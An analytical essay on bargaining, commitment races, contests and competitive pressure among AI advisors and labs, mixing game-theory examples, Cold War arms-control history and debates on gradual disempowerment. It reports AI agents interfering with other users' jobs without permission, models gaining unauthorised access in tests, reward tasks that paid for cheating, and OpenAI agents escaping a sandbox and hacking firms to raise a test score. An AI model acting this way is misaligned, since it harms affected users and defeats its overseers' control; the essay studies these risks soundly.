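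Agreeing on a principle of fairness may not be enough either, because several equilibria may satisfy it. Clifton (2020) makes this point in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, which considers developers who release separate AI systems to act for them. Suppose both systems are designed to take turns, but each has learned to take the first turn itself. They will stand firm together in one round and yield together in the next. The parties could also dispute whether taking turns is fair. In Clifton's unequal version of Chicken, it would give the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. To get equal payoffs of about 0.9, the player who does better from taking turns would have to yield twelve times for every seven times the other did.

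Stastny and colleagues found that agents did better if they accepted more than one idea of fairness. They failed to coordinate only when their lists of acceptable principles had nothing in common. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever principle a stubborn partner insists on. In the inspection example, if two flexible sides choose each agreement half the time, the decision to be flexible has these payoffs:

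| A's payoff, B's payoff | B is flexible | B insists on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| A insists on the larger total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each side wants to insist if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be flexible. In one equilibrium, each insists a third of the time, so both insist and get nothing in one case out of nine. If B could see that A had already made its advisor or delegate stubborn, B would do best to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself first.

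### Commitment races

A driver in a game of Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out the window, as long as the other driver sees it and can still swerve. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could get into similar contests. An AI that cares only about the consequences of its choices will give in to a threat it can't change. Rivals can exploit this by committing first, so each AI has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand.

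Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to resist and heavily punish bullying. Years later they meet and go to war because they define bullying differently. One thinks a bully is anyone who demands more than they would get under the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

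The two standards can lead to very different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each side has bound itself to accept no less than the share it considers fair, 67 for A and 50 for B, they can't reach a deal.

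Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system could make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to act before it was wise enough to see the mistake. Software may also be able to make permanent commitments more easily than people can. He says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. A forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that superintelligence would find a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

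Two sides can make incompatible commitments even if each tries to check the other's first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something they are dividing. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Faster verification would make such clashes less likely, but it would also make it easier to win by committing first.

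### Hair-trigger commitments made in good faith

In the 2021 exchange, a commenter described a similar failure, in which loyal AI systems make hair-trigger threats that lead to a war nobody chooses. The leaders in this story wrongly believe that the systems are excellent at bargaining, and each side is unsure how determined the other is. When something triggers the threats, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to stop it, or they decide that their AI systems are still their best hope.

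Shulman answered that such systems should be able to forecast the disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might assume a system was good at bargaining because it was better than people at many other things, especially if competition left little time for tests. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders could judge the systems correctly, that might be only because earlier research on cooperation between AI systems had succeeded, and Shulman had doubted that such research was especially useful.

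Clifton's work suggests one way a competent system could still fail. Suppose B's AI threatens to do damage worth 10 to A unless A gives up something worth 2. A should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B has really bound itself to carry out the threat. B's AI assumes that A will put the chance at 30 per cent, so it makes a binding threat. A actually puts it at 10 per cent and refuses, and B's AI carries out the threat. In Clifton's model this can't happen if both sides start from the same estimate and know it, but systems trained separately may not meet that condition.

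Shulman's reply is persuasive about blunders, because leaders told that their system's threats had a 40 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war would probably look for another strategy. It is weaker when the danger is smaller or the prize is large. In the earlier example with hidden costs, A's advisor correctly forecast a 40 per cent chance of war, and A still did better on average by making the risky demand. A leader could also accept a 2 per cent risk of war in each of a series of crises, and the chance of avoiding war through 35 of them would be slightly less than half.

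DiGiovanni proposes research on ways to make failed bargaining less destructive without first deciding what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In Fearon's example, A and B could agree to draw lots instead of fighting if their demands clash, with A having a 60 per cent chance of winning. A would then average 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. They would have to bargain exactly as they would if a clash still meant war, because if they feared losing a lottery less, they might both demand more. The loser would also have to accept the draw.

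DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such arrangements. In 2026 he was developing tests for AI behaviour and reasoning that would rule them out. A compulsory delay before any commitment became binding might also help. Each side could see the other's demand and withdraw its own, although both might wait for the other to withdraw first.

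Kosoy and Shulman expected aligned AI systems to be able to work out much of this themselves. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that people can't safely leave it to the systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate than the systems that come later. Developers could make their separate systems compatible or build one system together. Either way, rival developers would have to settle some questions of fairness before they had their best advisors to help.

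## What happens when rivals have advisors too

A government or company that consults an AI advisor will probably face rivals that have one too. In some rivalries, each side gains when the other becomes better informed. In others, critics are right that equal help cancels out. If both sides in a lawsuit hire better lawyers, neither becomes more likely to win, and both pay higher fees.

### A contest for a prize of 100

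The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a standard model of this kind of rivalry in 1980. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies such models to lawsuits, lobbying, elections and wars. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and neither gets back what it spends. If A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability

xʳ ÷ (xʳ + yʳ).

The number r measures how strongly effort decides the winner. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. At r = 1, a side that makes twice as much effort as its rival is twice as likely as the rival to win, and at r = 2 it is four times as likely.

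*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that each side spends 25r in equilibrium if r is at most 2. At r = 1, each spends 25, wins half the time and gains 25 on average. If B spends 25, A would gain slightly less by spending 20 or 30. Together they spend half the prize, although they could have tossed a coin for it and gained 50 each on average.

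Now suppose an advisor halves the cost of effort, so that a side gets twice as much lobbying or research for its money.

| Who has the advisor (r = 1) | Each side spends | A's chance of winning | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 25 | 50 per cent | 25 | 25 |
| A only | 22.2 | 67 per cent | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Both sides | 25 | 50 per cent | 25 | 25 |

If both sides have advisors, each spends the same as before and wins as often as before, so the help cancels out. But each side now makes twice the effort, which matters if effort means missiles or dangerous experiments. If each advisor also costs 5, both sides end up with 20 instead of 25, but neither gains by giving up its advisor, because a side that did so alone would end up with only 11.1.

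Advisors could also make the contest more decisive. If they prevented blunders on both sides, luck would matter less and the side that spent more would win more reliably. When r rises from 1 to 2, each side's spending rises from 25 to 50, so together they spend the whole value of the prize and each gains nothing on average. With three rivals, an r of 1.5 is enough to use up the whole prize, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

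The formula 25r fails above r = 2, where it would have each side spend more than it wins on average. Baye and colleagues show that rivals in equilibrium instead vary their spending unpredictably and, on average, together spend no more than the prize. Laboratory results fit this fairly well. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt with a prize of $8, players' combined spending was 56 per cent of the prize at r = 1 and 84 per cent at r = 3.

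Better advice doesn't have to increase waste. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) notes that rivals waste less when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If costs rise with the square of effort, two sides use up a quarter of the prize, instead of the half they use up when costs are proportional to effort. Advisors might have this effect if they helped each side with the easy improvements but not the hard ones.

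The exact cancellation also depends on the formula for each side's chance of winning. In Tullock's model, that chance depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but Hirshleifer pointed out that the results can be very different when it depends on the gap between them. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each unit of effort by which a side leads adds 0.8 percentage points to its chance of winning. An extra unit of effort is then worth 0.8. If it costs 1, neither side competes. If advisors cut the cost to 0.5, both sides start spending.

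In all these versions, the advisors help each side take a larger share of a fixed prize. They could also tell both sides how much they are wasting, but that wouldn't be enough to stop the waste. In the original contest, if B cut its spending from 25 to 5, A would do best to spend about 17 and would win more than three-quarters of the time, so the rivals would still need an agreement that both could trust.

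### When a rival's understanding helps

In the race game, A can gain a lot if B has a good advisor. Suppose q is 0.5 and A knows it, but B thinks racing is safe. B will race whatever A does, so A's best choice is to race too, which gives A an average payoff of 0.25. If B learned the truth, both going Slow would become an equilibrium, and A could get 3. Even if A's leaders were completely selfish, A's advisor should recommend helping B understand the danger.

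The United States tried something like this in the 1960s, when both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that an American system would force the Soviet Union to build more offensive missiles. Suppose each side wants to be sure that 100 of its missiles would get through. If A builds a defence that can stop 50, B builds 50 more missiles, and A is as exposed as before. If B then builds a defence, A builds more missiles too. Both sides have paid for defences and extra missiles, and neither is any safer.

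President Lyndon Johnson had McNamara make this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had proposed to Soviet leaders that both countries limit missile defences as well as offensive missiles.

Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the official record, shows how badly it went. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABMs did. He was shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson and McNamara repeated that they wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. Kosygin answered that talks about military budgets could only be academic while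 the Vietnam War continued. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes him as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. A government history held at the Reagan Library titles its account of the discussions "Talking Past One Another".

That summer the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official in Moscow what he thought had gone wrong. The official reported it to the secretary of state in a letter published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately, because the large audience had inhibited him. The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin had found his own private talk with McNamara much more convincing. But he said a diplomat could hardly hold his own in an argument on this subject, because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points he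 couldn't dispute. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military.

An AI advisor could have helped Dobrynin check those technical points, although the generals would have had advisors too. The advisor would have been less help with Soviet suspicions about American motives. The American official assured Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage, but a country that was trying to do so would have given the same assurance.

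Five years after Glassboro, the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits a network of American scientists and strategists with much of the thinking behind it. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had concluded that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. In Adler's account, the experts worked out a theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and eventually became part of the treaty. If he is right, one side's experts helped change how the other side understood the race, and both benefited.

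Other historians put more weight on politics. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer shows that some of the American officials who supported strict limits also wanted missile defences. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American technology to produce a far better system than the Soviet one. But in August 1969 the first phase of their twelve-site plan passed the Senate only on the vice president's casting vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for no more than two sites in the near future, so they wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When American negotiators proposed low limits in April 1970, the Soviet side immediately accepted the idea. Later, when Congress seemed willing to pay for more, the Defense Department asked for four American sites for every Soviet one.

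Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also emphasises the American public's revolt against the cost of the Cold War, which made new weapons hard to fund. He cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow wanted to turn its growing military power into diplomatic influence and prestige. By 1970, the Soviet Union was pressing for limits on the more advanced American defences while resisting American demands about offensive missiles. Soviet leaders could have wanted those limits because they were behind in the technology, even if they didn't accept McNamara's theory.

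These explanations are compatible with Adler's, since a theory can spread because it suits people for other reasons. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, so it is hard to tell how much persuasion mattered. The case shows more clearly that a government can have a selfish reason to teach its rival. It also shows how slowly such teaching can work, even when the argument is simple and the two leaders are in the same room. The arms race continued in areas the agreements did not cover, and the United States kept fitting several warheads to each missile.

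### Stronger advisors for the strong

Both superpowers had large staffs of experts, but many people who might rely on AI advisors would face opponents with far more resources. Kulveit raised this objection in 2025 to the idea that humans could keep control of their future if everyone had a personal AI representative. He thinks such representatives would help but would not be enough.

Kulveit finds it strange to expect that individuals would get loyal AI representatives while governments and AI companies did not. If everyone has one, the representatives probably won't be equally capable, because whoever pays for more computing gets a better one. Someone who sues a large company today already faces a better legal team, but the company relies on human brains, and a clever individual can sometimes outwit the best person it employs. Kulveit expects a cheap AI model to lose to a stronger one running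 on as much computing as a company can buy.

Tullock's contest illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a person and a company are in a legal dispute worth 100, with r at 1. If effort costs both of them the same, each gains 25 on average. If the company's AI makes its effort ten times cheaper, the company wins 91 per cent of the time and gains about 83 on average, while the person gains less than 1. A better advisor would help the person only if the company didn't improve its own by as much.

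Kulveit also expects companies to coordinate better. A company can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one strategy, while representatives of millions of people have millions of different goals. Companies now lose information and time by splitting their thinking among many employees, and AI could remove much of that loss. He concludes that individuals would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

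The replies show how much depends on the rules that AI representatives operate under. One commenter had proposed a government-run system that gave every citizen an equally powerful AI, adjusted to that person's values, to debate in a giant parliament. The commenter agreed with Kulveit that a free-for-all would favour the rich, who could afford faster and more numerous systems, and the reckless, who would let their AIs act with less supervision, and concluded that a government would have to ban it. Another reply argued that AI representatives of people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage.

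Equal advisors might not be enough either. A third commenter pointed out that some profitable strategies require a lot of capital, so the richest people could use their advisors to pull further ahead, even if only individuals had advisors and all the advisors were equally intelligent. A critic elsewhere asked what a representative could do for a worker whom robots had made unnecessary, since even with good advice the worker would have little to bargain with.

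A weaker party's position therefore depends on what it can get without a deal as well as on its advisor. In the race game at q = 0.2, B would get 0.64 by racing. B's advisor can protect it from a deal worth less than that, even if A's advisor is cleverer, as long as it can recognise such a deal. A rival government with its own chips and laboratories can fall back on racing. An unemployed person facing a large company may have no such alternative, although voters and shareholders still have some power as long as institutions respect their rights.

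A stronger advisor might also persuade a weaker one that a bad deal was good, as Kulveit suggested in reply to Greenblatt. If an individual relied on GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better model, Kulveit would expect the individual's representative to end up convinced of whatever the government wanted. He thinks researchers need a theory of how differences in intelligence affect the outcome of bargaining. His group studied this by having various AI systems negotiate with one another, but scaled the work down to almost nothing for lack of funding.

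### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues, whose comparison of separate agents with one shared agent came up earlier, provide more evidence on Kulveit's worry about coordination. They tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios where the users had no common goal but all needed the same limited resource, and where sensible compromises were available.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. In the second, four programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release, but the shared testing machines couldn't handle them all before the deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent succeeded if an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost the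 slot got a new one. In the fourth, users arranged group food orders and travel bookings, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent for all | Claude Opus 5: one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 per cent | 30 per cent | 32 per cent | 12 per cent |
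| Software release | 92 per cent | 81 per cent | 93 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Clinic | 84 per cent | 71 per cent | 74 per cent | 65 per cent |

The separate agents in these results could send one another messages. In the group bookings, a single agent honoured the user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Without messages, separate agents scored only 7 and 2 per cent at sharing the computing budget. But at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

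The gap depended heavily on how information was distributed. When each clinic patient explained everything in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 97 per cent of the time as a single agent and 93 per cent as separate agents. When the same information arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but the separate agents only 57 per cent.

As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by stopping or cutting back their jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that interferes may therefore raise the group's score while treating some users badly, and the score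 would not show this.

Some of these failures were fairly easy to fix. In the group bookings, agents almost always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the request in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a check that forced the agent to read its messages first, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without the check. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. The single agent didn't receive those instructions, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that separate agents can perform very well.

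The software release is closer to a dispute between rivals, because one user's success could prevent another's. The separate agents reached 97 per cent of the best possible result when they had a leader, everyone knew the release manager's order of priorities, and the leader began by dropping the last item. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order. But somebody had already decided whose work mattered most, and rival governments would have to negotiate that.

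These experiments therefore count against the hope that giving everyone a capable agent will be enough to produce cooperation. They are weaker evidence about a race between states, because the agents weren't trying to defeat one another. Each group also used a single model, so the results don't show what a strong agent would do to a weak one. Claude models judged whether agents had permission to interfere, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against human ones. The single agent helps measure what separate agents lose, but rivals who don't trust each other can't simply choose to share one.

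### Cooperation at other people's expense

If advisors do learn to coordinate well, they may help groups that outsiders would prefer to keep divided. In the earlier experiment with imaginary firms, if all three had cut production to the level that was best for them as a group, they would have earned about 613 more between them in each round than in equilibrium. Assuming that the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, which fits the profits in that game, their customers would have lost about 1,531, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar the firms made.

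Each firm could still earn more for a round by breaking such an arrangement. Under the grim trigger rule described earlier, the firms would respond to any cheating by returning to the equilibrium amount for good. The three firms can then keep production low if each values the next round's profits at 57 per cent or more of the present round's. A firm that values profits a year away at half of today's would cheat if its rivals could respond only once a year. If they could respond every month, it would value the next round's profits at about 94 per cent of the present round's, and the arrangement would hold.

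Pricing software that constantly watches competitors could therefore make a cartel more stable, even if no one's intentions improve. Detecting cheating quickly would also help A and B keep an agreement to go Slow. An intent-aligned advisor might recommend either arrangement, since it serves its principal and not the customers. It would need some other reason to refuse to help with a cartel, such as a law or a rule from its developer.

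States can also cooperate against weaker parties. European powers that fought one another still divided much of Africa among themselves. Cameron describes a less extreme case in the nuclear agreements of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it would reduce their own influence. Through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they asked most other countries to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. Many European governments distrusted the superpowers' efforts to preserve their dominance together at the expense of their allies' military options, and India, Pakistan, Israel and others refused to sign. The treaty may still have made everyone safer, since more nuclear powers would have meant more ways for a war to start.

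An agreement among leading AI companies to slow down would raise the same question. It would restrict supply, like a cartel, but it could also prevent a catastrophe. Suppose two companies are in the race game, and AI is worth 4 to the public if both race without a catastrophe and 3.5 if both go Slow. At q = 0.2, a race is worth only 2.56 to the public on average, so the agreement helps the public. At q = 0.05, a race is worth 3.61 on average, so the public would be slightly better off without the agreement. The companies would want the agreement in both cases, so if q were 0.05, they would have a reason to claim it was 0.2.

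## Whether actors can follow the advice under competition

Even if an advisor is right and its principal believes it, the principal may ignore the advice for fear that rivals would overtake anyone who followed it. This objection holds even if only one actor gives in to the temptation to race. Suppose ten AI firms start with equal shares of a market. Nine follow cautious advice throughout and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the tenth ignores it and grows by 50 per cent. After ten years the tenth firm has about half the market, and after twenty it has about 91 per cent.

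### The board that stops checking in

Critch's example is a company with an automated chief executive. At first the AI meets the board of directors regularly, and the board corrects decisions it dislikes. These meetings keep the company close to what the directors want, but they also slow it down. When the company starts to look slow beside its competitors, the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but no one arranges an agreement to do so. Critch cites antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one reason.

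The AI's warning is accurate, and the directors may well believe it. In the race game's terms, they still choose Race at a low q because they expect the other boards to do the same.

Christiano objected that this AI is misaligned. An AI that does what the directors want only while they are watching, and knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. An aligned AI could act quickly and still return the company's resources when the directors asked for them. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small failures add up. If each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable to the board, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all acceptable is only about 37 per cent. These failures would be fatal only if a single bad decision could do irreversible damage.

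Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was probably only slightly misaligned to begin with. If correcting it took a large fraction of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description would fit better. Critch worries that competition could make even a couple of days too long.

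Krueger makes a similar point about speed. Once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he thinks it will be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks for people to reach a thoughtful decision. Greenblatt replies that people can ask for advice without making every decision themselves. A company could let its AI run the business and have it report once a month on where the business was heading. If the AI kept working during the meeting, the company would lose very little time.

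A monthly report might not be enough if the danger grew slowly. Critch imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them gradually comes to favour efficient automated companies over those values, but the change is too subtle to prompt talks between the two cultures' leaders. By the time the first culture threatens to dominate the second, its own leaders are too weak to restrain the group, and the second culture follows its example. A growth advantage of 2 per cent a year would be easy to overlook, but it would double one side's relative size in 35 years. A good advisor could spot such a trend while it was still easy to stop, but the leaders would have to start bargaining before either side felt threatened.

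### Two teams and one survivor

Krueger reduced the objection to a small model in his 2025 debate with Greenblatt, excerpted in the Alignment Forum's collection of Krueger's comments and replies. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and an AI. The people start out in charge, and each team decides whether to keep them in charge for the next week. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same thing, provided they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive, but its people will no longer be in charge.

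Any plan that B's AI could choose is also open to A's AI, so B can at best match A. Suppose A's best plan raises its power from 100 to 110, and B's condition reduces B's gain by 1. B then ends the week at 109, with 99 per cent of A's power, and doesn't survive.

In the model, second place is worth nothing. If the teams instead divided the future in proportion to their power, B would keep 49.8 per cent of it. That share would last if keeping people in charge set B back only once. If B fell a further 1 per cent behind every week, its share would drop to about 37 per cent after a year and 7 per cent after five. Greenblatt thinks this is his main disagreement with Krueger.

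Krueger gives reasons to expect that careful actors will remain at a disadvantage. Even an AI that tries to do what its principal wants might tell them that it could build a more powerful successor, with a 90 per cent chance of that successor also being aligned. A principal who feared losing might accept. After seven such successors, the chance that all were aligned would be about 48 per cent. Krueger also expects careful checking to remain very expensive, which would favour people who release a system because it seems aligned.

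The two teams also start out equally strong, so even a tiny disadvantage decides the contest. In Greenblatt's version, described earlier, either team may start up to three months ahead. If caution delays B by d months, its chance of winning is (3 − d) ÷ 6. That gives B a 49 per cent chance after a day's delay and no chance after three months. Keeping people in charge therefore decides the contest only if the delay it causes is large compared with the usual gap between rivals.

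Krueger's model also leaves out any agreement between the teams. The people in A might not want one if they don't mind losing control. But suppose both teams do mind. Each values surviving with control at 1, surviving without it at v, and not surviving at 0. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of surviving. If only one hands control to its AI, that team survives.

| A's average payoff | B keeps people in charge | B hands over control |
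|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 0.5 | 0 |
| A hands over control | v | v ÷ 2 |

If v is between 0.5 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If v is below 0.5, it is an assurance game, in which each team would keep its people in charge if it trusted the other to do so. At v = 0.2, a team needs to be only 25 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. People who care a great deal about staying in charge could therefore benefit from the reassurance that advisors and inspectors might provide, even if survival is winner-take-all.

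### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano thinks people who act on human values will fall behind their competitors very slowly. In the 2021 exchange, he imagined an economy where people save 99 per cent of their income on average and he saves only 95 per cent. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The loss would be smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. His own wealth would grow by a factor of

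10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900,

so his share would fall to about 69 per cent of what it had been. To lose half of it, he would have to save only about 92 per cent.

| Saving rate, when the average is 99 per cent | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent |

The correction strengthens Christiano's argument. Someone who spent 5 per cent of a vast income on human purposes would lose some influence but would still be thousands of times richer. He adds that taxes usually transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars take far more than taxes. On this view, leaders should worry more about fighting a thriftier rival than about it slowly outgrowing them, and their advisors should concentrate on treaties that prevent war.

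But the argument depends on safety measures doing little to slow a group's growth. If they halved its growth rate, its share would fall to 1 per cent over the same period. Christiano recognises that the slowdown could be large if it is hard to align an AI with even one person, and he thinks work on that problem is the best way to reduce the slowdown.

Critch accepts that supporting people will cost very little in the long run, but he worries about the early years, when it will cost more and rivals will be closely matched. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of the world's output today. Another commenter replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are now takes nearly all of it. Both shares would shrink as the economy grew, and after hundredfold growth, today's standard of living would take about 1 per cent of output. But a government would have to get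 through the transition first.

The same commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the other has ten AI workers. If the person does as much as one AI worker, the first company gets six workers' output and the second gets ten. Investors would prefer the second, which could cut its prices until the first went bankrupt.

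Greenblatt agrees that people might quickly lose their jobs. But he distinguishes working for a company from owning it, and says what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Shareholders don't slow a company down by owning it. This is a good answer to the claim that competition must remove every human from power, but it offers much less to people who own nothing. The commenter also asked whether a country that supported its unemployed citizens would lose to one that spent everything on power.

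### Leaders and the institutions they run

Greenblatt's argument that people will ask how to keep power applies best to people who already have some. Krueger doubts such people will stay in their posts. He expects competition to favour decision-makers who care most about immediate political survival and feel powerful even as they hand more decisions to AI. He also sees ideologies emerging that welcome the arms race or an AI takeover, which would make handing over control seem admirable.

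Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks Greenblatt overestimates how much control leaders have even now. He thinks a chief executive or prime minister partly pursues personal aims and also serves the institution, for example by expanding the company or preserving the state's power. In return, the leader gets status, money and some influence. Kulveit thinks this bargain is mostly unconscious, so leaders believe they are doing what is best.

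If a chief executive becomes convinced that q is 0.5 and orders a slowdown, but the board replaces her with someone who will race, the company's choice doesn't change. An advisor loyal to her might recommend that she keep her job and campaign for rules that bind every company, while one loyal to the company might never raise the question.

If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve one person, such as the president, the country is moving toward dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. He also imagines an honest assistant telling a citizen that only a massive reform of government can prevent human disempowerment. The assistant then declines to explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are watching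 it.

His historical example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still acts in the king's name, but he no longer controls it. A critic replied that British kings didn't lose power quietly or unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The history does suggest that rulers notice when their power is at risk, but that they can still lose it.

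In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power if AI systems were aligned. He points out that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. They could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their actions were leading, and would have a strong reason to stop competing before they all lost control. He thinks they would probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable, and that AI could help them coordinate. Because the danger would grow gradually, people could also respond as they came to understand it. At worst, he suggests, leaders could shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, then take control of the delegates' resources.

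Davidson thinks that a few people gaining extreme power and misaligned AI causing a catastrophe are each about ten times as likely as aligned AI leaving every human powerless. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since an aligned system might be less selfish and more competent than the people it replaced.

Kulveit disputes Davidson's claim that a few dozen people are in control, because he thinks institutions largely control those people. Even if Davidson is right, his reply mainly concerns the permanent loss of all human power. Those people could keep control of their AI systems and still race each other into a war. A repeated game would help only if they were patient enough and nobody expected to gain a decisive lead.

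Davidson also describes a scenario in which he would be wrong. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and several blocs of countries develop their own systems. Using somewhat misaligned AI brings a large advantage, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it. They say they don't care what happens in twenty years, or that an AI's pointless projects are as worthwhile as human ones. Most choose assistants that play down the danger, and they dismiss rigorous studies showing that these assistants reason badly about it. Those who still want the truth use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Truthful advisors are available throughout but have little effect, because the people who consult them keep losing influence.

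### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies have said that competition prevents them from acting on their own fears. At Davos in January, an interviewer suggested to Dario Amodei that Anthropic could slow down. He answered that it couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. In June, the company said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

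Yet Anthropic slowed some of its own work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the tasks it used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and the company was creating new ones faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks.

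OpenAI had a more serious incident. In July, the company revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some AI development for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons. It had also decided that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause. Heath (2026) found that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the announcement, and that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. If that work made up a quarter of the company's computing, the monitoring would add 5 per cent to the total.

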